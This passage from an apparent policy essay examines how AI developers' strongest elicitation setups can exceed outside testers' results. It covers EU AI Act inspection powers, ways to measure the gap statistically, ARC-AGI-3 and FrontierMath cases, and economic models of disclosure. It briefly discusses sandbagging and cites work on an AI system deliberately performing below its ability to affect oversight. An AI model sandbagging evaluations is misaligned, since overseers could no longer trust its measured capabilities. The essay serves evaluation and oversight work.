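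The engineer also has to feel free to mention it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on "sensitive company information". Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. Whichever account is right, formal access to staff is of little use if they think they might lose their jobs for speaking candidly.

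### Voluntary standards and American rules

Companies and evaluators can agree on terms in advance. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test. It also recommends showing evaluators any relevant system prompts, training information, known vulnerabilities and existing internal results, and letting them fine-tune a model if its users can. Testers who saw the internal results would learn that a higher score exists, which would reveal the disclosure gap, but they might not learn how to reproduce the score.

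Outside testers' binding rights come mainly from the EU. AEF-1 binds only those who adopt it, and the White House accord is voluntary. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but as enacted it gives evaluators no right of access.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers (its term for developers) of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, is the Code's section on dangerous capabilities. The Code defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model so that a test can measure the full range of capabilities the model is likely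 to attain.

Suppose the safety team at a developer that has signed the Code reports that a model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks. Another team at the company has a scaffold with which the same model solves 54.

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with methods such as scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and more computing time, and to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also test the model in the way they expect customers to use it, for instance with equivalent scaffolding.

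If the second team's scaffold belongs to a planned product, the safety team should have tested with something equivalent, and the developer has probably broken its commitment. The case is harder if the scaffold is a research prototype. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and a developer could argue that a technique known only to its own staff goes beyond that. It could then meet the standard of the field and still report 14 fewer tasks than its own best result. But signatories are also to interpret the Code's terms in light of their purpose, and it is hard to see how ignoring a scaffold known to be better minimises under-elicitation.

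The Code also requires the developer to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time a model goes on the market. The report must describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities in each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. This exception is narrow for a company selling software in Europe, but it could cover most of the report if a state were the inspected party.

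Measure 10.1 adds a detailed description of the evaluations, "including their results and strategies", which the developer must provide on request and keep for at least ten years. Both documents concern evaluations that the developer conducted under the Code, so in the example they would cover the 40 and could leave out the 54. They only describe the evaluations and give a tester nothing to run.

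The Code requires every full evaluation to be reproducible, which could lead a developer to share something runnable. An evaluation is reproducible if others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, which lets other researchers validate a result or improve on it. One way to show this is to securely release adequate amounts of test data, evaluation code and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, which would amount to handing over a setup. But the Code gives this only as an example, alongside peer review and the use of public interfaces, and a developer could meet the requirement with the setup that produced the 40.

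Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to arrange independent external evaluations unless the model is no riskier than an accepted one or a proper search finds nobody qualified. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators receive adequate access, including a helpful-only version of the model where appropriate. They also receive time, computing power, and engineering support to fix bugs or refusals that might artificially lower the score, along with information such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results.

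The list does not mention prompts or scaffolds from the developer's own tests, but the Code's glossary treats any list introduced by "including" as a minimum. An evaluator could go further and reasonably argue that its own test has to meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2, so the developer has to supply whatever the evaluator needs to meet it. The developer might reply that it chose the evaluator for its independent methods and that the state of the art is available in the published literature.

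Reports can also lag behind what the developer knows. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that its safety case no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update at least every six months. If a scaffold raised the best score from 54 to 60 without clearly undermining the safety case, the AI Office might therefore not learn of it for six months.

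### Questions that a developer must answer

The AI Office can request information without waiting for a report. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies. The Code is a way of showing compliance and includes adequate elicitation, so information about a better setup would plausibly qualify. The Commission's formal enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

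The Commission's request has to specify what information it wants, but the Commission may not know what to ask for. If it asks how the developer elicited the model in its reported hacking evaluation, the developer can answer truthfully and completely by describing the setup that produced the score of 40. The developer has to disclose the 54 if the Commission asks for the highest score anyone in the company has obtained on comparable tasks, along with the setup that produced it.

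Under Article 101, the Commission can enforce the request by fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provision covers negligence as well as intent, so a safety team that answered without asking its colleagues about better scaffolds might expose the company to a fine. The company remains responsible even if its lawyers supply the answer.

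### Access at the level of an employee

Where information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details.

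Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission may ask for source code, model weights, "internal access", access to the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs. Access may extend to all levels that the provider grants its employees, and the provider must ensure that no technical or other constraints materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speed and throughput requirements, which would prevent a provider from offering access too slow for long agentic tests.

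The Commission may require the provider to disable logging of the Commission's access where this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the inspectors' held-out tasks in its logs and tune its next model on them.

Article 2 does not name prompts, scaffolds or elicitation techniques, so it is debatable whether "internal access" covers them. An employee who tests the company's models can open its scaffolds, read the logs of past tests and run the helpful-only version. If the Commission can have every level of employee access, it can have that employee's. A provider that withheld the scaffolds would also arguably be imposing a constraint that impedes the evaluation.

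On the other hand, the article concerns access to the model. Its final paragraph refers to elements "of the general-purpose AI model", and a scaffold is separate software. The AI Act also deals with internal testing elsewhere, in Article 92, which lets the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests before requesting access. This suggests that the drafters saw such matters as information to ask for. It is also not obvious that declining to help a tester counts as constraining them.

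The first reading seems better for anything stored on the provider's systems, because the regulation's list of forms of access is expressly open-ended. It is much weaker for what staff know but haven't written down, because Article 2 gives the Commission access to systems but doesn't require employees to explain them. An inspector with full employee access could find hundreds of scaffolds and no indication of which is strongest. The Commission's decision has to specify the tools and components that the provider must make available, so it should explicitly list the scaffolds and test logs.

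The Commission may appoint independent experts for this work. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Organisations that have recently worked inside AI companies know the most about elicitation, but they are also the most likely to have such contracts. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but it may lead the Commission to choose experts who have more to learn from the provider.

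In the example, the Code obliges the developer to test with the better scaffold if it is part of a planned product, and to describe the setup it reported. Neither the Code nor the Act obliges the developer to volunteer the setup that produced the 54 just because it is the developer's best. It must disclose that setup once the Commission asks a precise enough question under Article 91. The Commission can then list the scaffold in an access decision under Article 92 and test the model with it. Only the Commission has these powers, and an international inspectorate would have no equivalent unless the parties wrote one into their agreement.

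## How to measure the gap, and what has been measured

An external tester can measure the disclosure gap by running the same version of a model on the same held-out tasks with its own setup and with the developer's, then comparing the scores. Hardly any published comparisons change only the setup. Most also change the model, the computing budget or the tasks, so only part of the difference in scores comes from what the developer knew.

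### Running the comparison

The inspectorate has to use the same model version in both setups because new models and new scaffolds tend to arrive together. In an illustration in *Frontier Lag*, performance falls to 53% of its earlier level after a move to a weaker scaffold, but the same step also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies can also update a hosted model without renaming it, so the inspectorate should alternate the two setups over the same few days.

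The tasks must be new to both setups. The Decoder reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a scaffold hand-built for a familiar puzzle game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. To keep tuning separate from scoring, the inspectorate can use the split from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which assigns a few tasks to exploration, 70 to 80% to tuning and the rest to the reported score.

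When an inspectorate compares its own setup with the developer's, both need a fair chance to adapt to the tasks. If the inspectorate tunes its prompts on 300 tasks much like the final ones but runs the developer's setup exactly as it arrived, the comparison will favor its own setup and understate the gap. The developer's engineers should get the same tuning tasks and the same amount of time. If the inspectorate does not want to show them any tasks, it should say so beside the result.

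Both setups should also have the same budget, stated in tokens, attempts and hours. If the developer's strongest setup needs more than the inspectorate had planned to spend, the inspectorate can add a third run with its own setup and the developer's budget. The difference between the inspectorate's two runs is the effect of the larger budget, and any remaining gap with the developer's result comes from the setup itself.

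One run per setup is rarely enough. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, ran the same setup twice on one ARC-AGI-3 puzzle game and got scores of 58 and then 18 out of 100. Developers and testers should also agree beforehand on the number of runs and how to treat crashes, since choosing which runs count afterwards can change the result.

### A worked example

Suppose an agreement restricts any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and the inspectorate has 200 held-out tasks. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The model solves 84 of them (42%) with the inspectorate's setup and 118 (59%) with the developer's, a gap of 17 percentage points. Let p_T and p_K be the two shares and n the number of tasks. If we treat the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

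SE = √[(p_T(1 − p_T) + p_K(1 − p_K)) / n] = √[(0.42 × 0.58 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 200] ≈ 0.049

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from about 7 to 27 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size remains quite uncertain.

The choice of setup changes whether the model passes. The inspectorate's score has a 95% interval of about 35 to 49%, entirely below the limit, so an inspectorate working alone would have cleared the model with apparent confidence. The developer's setup gives an interval of 52 to 66%, entirely above the limit. An ordinary error bar reflects only chance in which tasks the test included and leaves out the choice of setup, which matters more here.

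The two samples are not really independent, because both setups face the same tasks, and the inspectorate can use this to get a tighter estimate. It counts b, the tasks that only the developer's setup solves, and c, the tasks that only its own setup solves. Suppose b is 44 and c is 10. Then

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √[54 − 34² / 200] / 200 ≈ 0.035

and the interval narrows to about 10 to 24 points. The ten tasks that only the inspectorate's setup solved are also informative. Together the two setups solved 128 tasks, or 64%, and an attacker could try both. The inspectorate should report this combined figure alongside the gap, with the reminder that two attempts at a task succeed more often than one.

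Measuring the gap precisely takes many tasks. With 25 held-out tasks instead of 200, a gap of 17 points would have an interval of roughly −10 to 44, and the developer could plausibly claim that there was no gap. Under the Network's percentages, an inspectorate would need between 670 and 1,000 tasks to keep 200 for the final score. But the Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks available for tuning usually matters more. An inspectorate that can tune adequately on 100 tasks could manage with about 300 in total.

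Now suppose that the developer's setup used ten times as many tokens as the inspectorate's, and that the inspectorate's setup solves 96 tasks when given the developer's token budget. Of the 34 extra tasks that the developer's setup solved, 12 came from the larger budget and 22 from the setup itself. A duty to disclose would help with the 22. For the other 12, the inspectorate needs to know how much to spend and have the money to spend it.

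### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest public example of how much the setup can matter is from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and ARC Prize published the model's scores under two harnesses. Both tests used the Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize does not publish but which pass through the model provider's servers during testing. The score runs from 0 to 100 and compares the number of actions the model needed with the number people needed. Astra's best result was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, a gap of 37 points.

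The Standard harness is ARC Prize's generic scaffold, which tells the model it can write down anything it may need later. The adapter instead retains the model's private reasoning and summarises old moves. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to choose what to keep. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. By default, it gives models no extra tools, such as code execution.

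ARC Prize ran both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
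| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The adapter runs cost less at every level, so a larger budget can't explain their higher scores. The model and the games were also the same, which leaves the scaffold as the explanation. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. But the adapter runs scored at least 35 points higher in all six comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. If anything, the table understates the advantage, because a model that already scores 99% has almost no room to improve.

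This comparison isolates the effect of the setup well, but it isn't evidence of secrecy. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features available to any OpenAI API customer.

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came closer to a true disclosure gap. By OpenAI's count, the two settings, retained reasoning and summaries of old moves, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with one-sixth of the output tokens. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet said there had been "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" over how best to test its models, particularly the summarising, and welcomed the company's "starting to figure out the answer". If he is right, OpenAI did not know its strongest setup for this test at first either, so part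 of the shortfall was initially an unknown gap. That part became a disclosure gap when OpenAI found the better setup and closed when OpenAI published it.

Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. An inspectorate has reason to be less strict, since an attacker would willingly build a scaffold for one kind of attack. It should still exclude anything that gives away the held-out tasks.

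### Which part of the setup made the difference

Lencevicius, who works at Microsoft, broke down the gap between ARC Prize's two scaffolds by changing the scaffold one step at a time. He ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games and averaged the scores.

- The Standard harness scored 9 points.
- The same scaffold scored 63 when it summarised old moves instead of dropping them.
- It fell to 36 when he also removed the invitation to take notes.
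- The Provider Adapter, which has no such invitation but returns the model's private reasoning, scored 72.

Summaries and notes together therefore recovered 86% of the 63-point gap without any provider-specific features. A competent outsider could have added both in an afternoon, which suggests that much of a developer's apparent private advantage is ordinary engineering that the tester has left out.

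The evidence for the other steps is much weaker. Lencevicius counted one run per game and setup, and he chose games that already had a large published gap. He had fixed his rules in advance, but after one run failed, he raised the limit on summary length and replaced the run. The failed run scored 71 and the replacement scored 18. Returning the model's reasoning accounts for 57% of the gap with the replacement run and 35% with the original. The shares for all the steps add up to more than 100% because removing the notes lowered the score. Lencevicius disclosed all of this, but in an inspection, the developer and the testers would have had good reason to dispute which run counted.

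A second experiment tested when a poor scaffold does damage. A low-cost OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, worked through short episodes in which it saw a fact early on and needed it later. With the full history, it always used the fact correctly. When the scaffold dropped old turns but the model could look the fact up again, the model still succeeded in all 200 episodes. When it could not look the fact up, it succeeded in 15, about what guessing among ten options would give. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast.

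If this carries over to real tests, an inspector can predict where a weak scaffold will hide a capability. The risk is greatest in long tasks where the model has to work something out and remember it, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system. It is smaller in programming, where the model can reopen the file. However, Lencevicius tested only synthetic episodes and does not claim that the result transfers.

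Strong scaffolds also come from outside the developer. The team behind Strands Agents reports that its open-source scaffold took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher score is the vendor's own figure and may come from different games than the official one. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a model solved 65.8% of the levels in a sequence of ARC-AGI-3 games with a scaffold and 25.8% without one. Neither comparison includes the developer's own best result, so neither measures the disclosure gap. But they suggest that the developer's best setup may not be the best available, so an inspectorate that receives it should still try others.

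### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 could solve about 25% of them. When Epoch tested the released model in April 2025, the model solved around 10% (Dataconomy, 2025). At least three things besides the scaffold differed between the two tests, though people often cite this as a case of outsiders failing to reproduce a developer's score.

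OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% came from different versions of o3. ARC Prize, which had tested a version before release, said the public one was "tuned for chat/product use" and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested, according to TechCrunch. The computing budget probably differed too, since OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI had also published a lower score, which matched Epoch's. The problems may have differed as well, since Epoch used a set of 290 and thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180.

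If those were the two sets, chance would not explain the 15-point difference, because its 95% interval runs from about 8 to 22. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 15 points came from the model, the budget, the problems or the scaffold. The difference looks mainly due to compute and partly due to a different model, so it is poor evidence of a disclosure gap.

The smaller o3-mini is a better candidate. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts OpenAI's report that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems at high reasoning effort with a Python tool. Epoch measured 11% at the same effort setting with its own scaffold. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal scaffold, more computing power or different problems, but had no way to check these explanations, writing, "We lack full insight into their methods." OpenAI could have settled the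 matter by running its scaffold on Epoch's problems with a stated token limit.

OpenAI also commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges, and it has exclusive access to some of the problems. The problems were therefore not held out from the developer as an inspection would require. Epoch now publishes its prompt, its Python tool and its limit of one million tokens per problem in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so a developer can reproduce Epoch's setup, but Epoch cannot reproduce the developer's. In June 2026 Epoch also corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Both sides' 2025 scores therefore came from a partly faulty test, and a faulty problem can hide a real difference between two setups because both setups fail it.

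### Larger budgets

The British test of token budgets on simulated computer networks measured the effect of compute alone, not a disclosure gap. It still matters for an agreement. If the inspectorate stops at 10 million tokens and a criminal group can afford 100 million, the inspectorate's score will understate what the group could do with the model, even if the inspectorate has the developer's exact scaffold.

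The inspectorate should test at three or more budgets and report the whole curve. If the score has stopped rising by the largest budget, more money probably won't change the conclusion. If the score is still rising towards the limit in the agreement, the inspectorate should not report the model as below that limit.

An inspectorate also cannot make up for a poor scaffold by spending more. In the Astra results, the most expensive run with the Standard harness cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while the cheapest run with the adapter cost $17,332 and scored 98.6%.

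### Developers' own coding tools

The main null result is METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own simple scaffolds. This does not rule out a modest advantage, because a comparison with too few tasks can miss a small difference. Older results also point the other way, including 2024 METR work, cited in *Frontier Lag*, in which elicitation made a much larger difference than model version on certain agentic tasks.

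Lencevicius's second experiment suggests one possible reason why the scaffold mattered so much on ARC-AGI-3 and so little for METR. A model working on software can recover most of what it forgets by rereading the files, while a model playing an unfamiliar game has to remember the rules it has worked out. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same two scaffolds on both kinds of task. If it is correct, a null result in programming would give an inspectorate little reassurance about, say, a long intrusion into an unfamiliar network.

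### Open-weight models

OpenAI's 2025 worst-case study of its gpt-oss models is the most thorough published attempt by a developer to elicit dangerous capabilities from its own model. The study estimates K, the developer's best known result, but not the size of the unknown gap. Its comparison with rival models does not show a disclosure gap, because the models differed. The ranking might have been different if a rival's developer had fine-tuned its own model just as hard.

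The same models provide probably the cleanest published example of a disclosure gap. OpenAI's score for the larger model on SWE-bench Verified was 36 points higher than the model's score on the public leaderboard. If both evaluations used all 500 tasks, the 95% interval for this difference is about 31 to 42 points. Reasoning effort is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since OpenAI's setup scored about 22 points above the leaderboard result even at low effort.

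The weights were public, so outsiders could experiment as long as they liked, but they still took seven months to match OpenAI's score on the smaller model. An inspectorate with a closed model and 20 business days would have had much less chance of finding the answer.

### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have compared a developer's strongest internal setup for eliciting a dangerous capability with an outside tester's setup on the same held-out tasks. The comparisons above used puzzle games, mathematics and programming, or changed something other than the setup. There is no public estimate of the disclosure gap for biology. The 37-point gap on puzzle games is therefore no basis for assuming a similar gap in the tests relevant to an agreement.

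We also don't know how quickly a tester catches up without help. If a skilled team can usually close most of the gap in two weeks, an agreement could simply give inspectors more time. If it takes seven months, as it did for the smaller gpt-oss model, extra time won't be enough. Nor has anyone compared testers who receive only a developer's files with testers who can also question its engineers, which would show how much the engineers' unwritten know-how helps.

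The academic literature can't supply this missing information. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclose whether the testers turned reasoning on, so most published scores for these models lack basic information needed to compare setups.

Such a study need not be expensive. Lencevicius spent $750 on model calls for all his experiments, though tests of dangerous capabilities on the largest models would cost far more. The main obstacle is access, since the study needs both the developer's internal setup and tasks the developer has not seen. METR's team inside Anthropic may be the first outside group in a position to have both.

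## Should developers be obliged to disclose their strongest setup?

An agreement should probably require developers to hand over the strongest setup they know of, because those with the most to hide have little reason to volunteer it. The requirement has drawbacks, and it works only if developers must also look for strong setups and testers keep doing their own work. No inspectorate has operated with such a requirement in place, so the argument for it draws on company testing and on economists' models of disclosure between buyers and sellers.

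### What a test should measure

A test should reflect what the model can do when the developer runs it. In the earlier invented example, the inspectorate gets a model to solve 31 of 100 tasks and the developer gets it to solve 54. People at the company can already get the higher score, and so could anyone who stole both the model and the scaffold. The argument is stronger between states, because the inspected state may be the one whose use of the model the others fear, and it would be able to solve the 54 tasks even if inspectors reported only 31.

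Companies accept a similar standard for their own tests. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, promises tests with the "best presently-available scaffolds", the highest system settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The aim is to approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model. A duty to disclose would let the inspectorate's test meet the same standard.

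A duty to disclose would also save time. Outsiders took seven months to match OpenAI's score for its smaller gpt-oss model, and testers of closed models usually get no more than 20 business days. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that few experts combine rigorous elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. If one of them spends three weeks out of four rediscovering a tool format the developer already knew, little time is left to look for what the developer missed.

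These two points would not justify an obligation if developers disclosed their best setups anyway. There is a respectable economic argument that they would.

### When silence counts against a party

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes holding between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers cannot see inside, but they know the seller has counted the apples, and they can check any label after the sale, so the seller does not lie. If a box has no label, a buyer can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, a buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

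With many firms, the same logic works step by step, in a process economists call unravelling. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) credits the argument to Paul Milgrom's 1981 work. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 report their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by reporting. Once they report, the average among the silent falls to 2.45, so more students report, and this continues until no student gains by staying silent.

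If AI testing worked like this, a developer with a small disclosure gap would reveal its setup to avoid looking like one with a large gap, and a duty to disclose would be unnecessary. But Grossman's argument requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. It also requires the seller to be able to prove good news. This is hard for an AI developer, whose good news is that its model can do no more than it has shown, because running a setup only proves the minimum the model can do. A developer whose best result is 45 tasks can demonstrate that result, but not that no setup in the company reaches 54. The most it can offer is a log of everything its staff tried, and the inspectorate would have to trust that the log was complete.

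### When silence is safe

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not hurt their firms' earnings. His answer, as Smith explains it, is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Because managers without news have average prospects, investors do not assume the worst about a silent manager, so managers with bad news can conceal it by staying silent.

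In a hypothetical example, 100 developers each submit a model, and every model passes under the inspectorate's own setup. Forty developers know a stronger setup, which would take the model over the limit in 30 cases. The other ten disclose theirs to clear themselves of suspicion, assuming the inspectorate believes their logs. The 30 stay silent, as do the 60 who know of nothing stronger. The inspectorate can't tell which of the 90 silent developers are concealing a setup that would change the verdict, so if it restricts them all, it punishes 60 who have hidden nothing.

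Now suppose that 96 developers know of a stronger setup, and that it crosses the limit for 72 of them. Only four of the silent developers don't know of one, so a developer who stays silent is almost certainly concealing a stronger setup.

| | 40 know a stronger setup | 96 know a stronger setup |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose, and stay under the limit | 10 | 24 |
| Silent and concealing | 30 | 72 |
| Silent and ignorant | 60 | 4 |
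| Share of silent developers who conceal | 33% | 95% |

If q is the share of developers who know a stronger setup and r is the share of those whose setup crosses the limit, the share of silent developers who conceal is

qr / (qr + 1 − q)

In both columns r is 75%, so the whole difference comes from how common it is to know a stronger setup.

The example holds the developers' behaviour fixed, but in practice they would respond to how the inspectorate reads silence. Smith's notes cover this with a version of Dye's model that Jung and Kwon published in 1988, in which news can be anywhere on a scale from bad to good. An informed party discloses anything better than a threshold T. At the threshold, disclosure and silence are equally attractive, so T equals the value that the audience assigns to silence:

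T = [pμ + (1 − p) ∫ₐᵀ x f(x) dx] / [p + (1 − p) F(T)]

Here p is the chance that a party is uninformed, μ is the average news, a is the worst possible news, and f and F describe how news is distributed. If news is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the solution is T = √p / (1 + √p). When 60% of parties are uninformed, informed parties conceal the worst 44% of news. When only 4% are uninformed, they conceal the worst 17%. If p falls to zero, everyone discloses, as in Grossman's model.

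When an AI developer doesn't disclose a strong setup, its ignorance of one is often plausible. For instance, outsiders can't tell which of the five large companies whose published evaluations mention no elicitation method have strong setups. In Dye's model, a company benefits from publishing little about its elicitation because that makes its silence about a strong setup look more innocent.

A better-known company that describes its elicitation in detail can't plausibly claim ignorance, but it can plausibly claim to be protecting a secret. Smith also presents a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which disclosure has a cost c, for example because it helps competitors. Firms disclose only news at or above a threshold T, where T − c equals the average of the news below T. If news is spread evenly from 0 to 1, T is 2c, so a cost equal to a tenth of the range keeps firms with the worst fifth of news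 silent, even though everyone knows they have the information.

A duty to disclose removes both excuses by requiring every developer to answer. A developer that falsely says "We know of nothing stronger" then breaches the agreement, although this deters nobody unless the inspectorate has some chance of catching it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) reaches a related formal result for an AI system that can choose to perform below its true ability. Once a score determines how much control others will exert, the evaluation is "not merely a measurement device". The same reasoning plausibly applies to a developer that chooses which setup to show.

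These are models, and nobody has yet observed AI developers under a disclosure rule. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists whether compulsory capability disclosures would reduce gaming as a question for future simulations.

### A duty may discourage the search

A developer can't disclose a setup it hasn't found, so a duty to disclose gives it a reason not to look for stronger ones. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found this effect among sellers who can test their own products: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Without a duty, buyers suspect that a silent seller tested the product and disliked the result, but when a duty is enforced, they assume the seller did not test, so sellers can skip testing without raising suspicion.

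In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model product testing that costs firms money. Firms in the model test less when disclosure is mandatory because they can no longer hide a bad result, and either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose a search for better setups costs a developer $1 million and brings $20 million in product improvements. It also has a 30% chance of finding a setup that takes the model over the limit, which would cost the developer $100 million in sales if the inspectorate learned of it. Without a duty to disclose, the developer gains $19 million by searching, but with one it expects to lose $11 million, so it does not search. The disclosure gap closes, but only because the developer has stopped finding better setups.

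Polinsky and Shavell argue that if a government could perfectly regulate how hard firms search for information, it would be desirable to require them to disclose what they find. An agreement can attempt this with a clause that sets a minimum search. But Polinsky and Shavell also warn that regulators usually know too little to regulate this well. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A list of required elicitation techniques would have similar gaps and would go out of date much faster.

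The objection is also less damaging to an inspectorate than it first appears, because the inspectorate records 31 whether the developer conceals the 54 or never finds it. The main loss is that a developer that doesn't know what its model can do may build weaker safeguards. Developers also search for commercial reasons, since customers pay for models that can handle long tasks, and scaffolds built for those customers probably help with hacking too. The incentive to stop looking is strongest for work with no market, such as fine-tuning a model on dangerous biology, so a minimum search should concentrate there.

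*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) presents a model in which people spend too much on finding things out before a sale if disclosure is voluntary, and requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. A developer resembles a seller, but the parties to an AI agreement want more effort spent on finding things out, so the model gives only limited support for requiring developers to disclose their strongest setup.

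### Trade secrets and dangerous tools

Developers can fairly object that their setups are valuable and easy to copy, and that an inspectorate would see several competitors' scaffolds. The Frontier Model Forum says testers should receive "only the minimum information necessary". It adds that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a result perfectly if the techniques rely on sensitive intellectual property or infrastructure that a company can't share securely.

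However, developers can apply the trade-secret label too broadly. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) cites a warning that companies learn to use it for embarrassing information because doing so stalls demands for disclosure, though the article also accepts that disclosure has social costs. Some apparent secrets are already public, like the two settings that roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A developer could reasonably be asked to identify which parts of its setup are secret and to hand over the rest without special protection. Under the duty, the secret parts would go to an inspectorate, which can be bound to confidentiality, rather than to the public.

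The setup may also be dangerous, and each additional copy is another that could be stolen. A setup that raises a model's hacking score from 31 to 54 does the same for a thief who has the model. In an international agreement, some of the inspectors may be citizens of a rival state. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that because testers rely on tools that attackers lack, it is critical to keep the model from being stolen.

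The risk of disclosure depends on which part of the setup is shared. A scaffold tuned to one model may be of little use with another. A helpful-only model is far more dangerous, but inspectors can use it on the developer's machines without taking a copy. The hardest case is fine-tuning data for biology or cyberattacks, which a thief could use to fine-tune any capable open-weight model. Secure handover methods can reduce this risk, but some material may have to stay on the developer's premises.

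### Whether testers can stay independent

Testers who begin with the developer's setup may adopt its blind spots. If the developer never thought of giving the model a certain tool, testers may not think of it either, and may spend their weeks refining the setup they received. The Frontier Model Forum values outside tests partly because they use different methods, and argues that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions in different ways. A dishonest developer could also mislead testers by giving them a scaffold that works well in general but badly on the tasks that matter.

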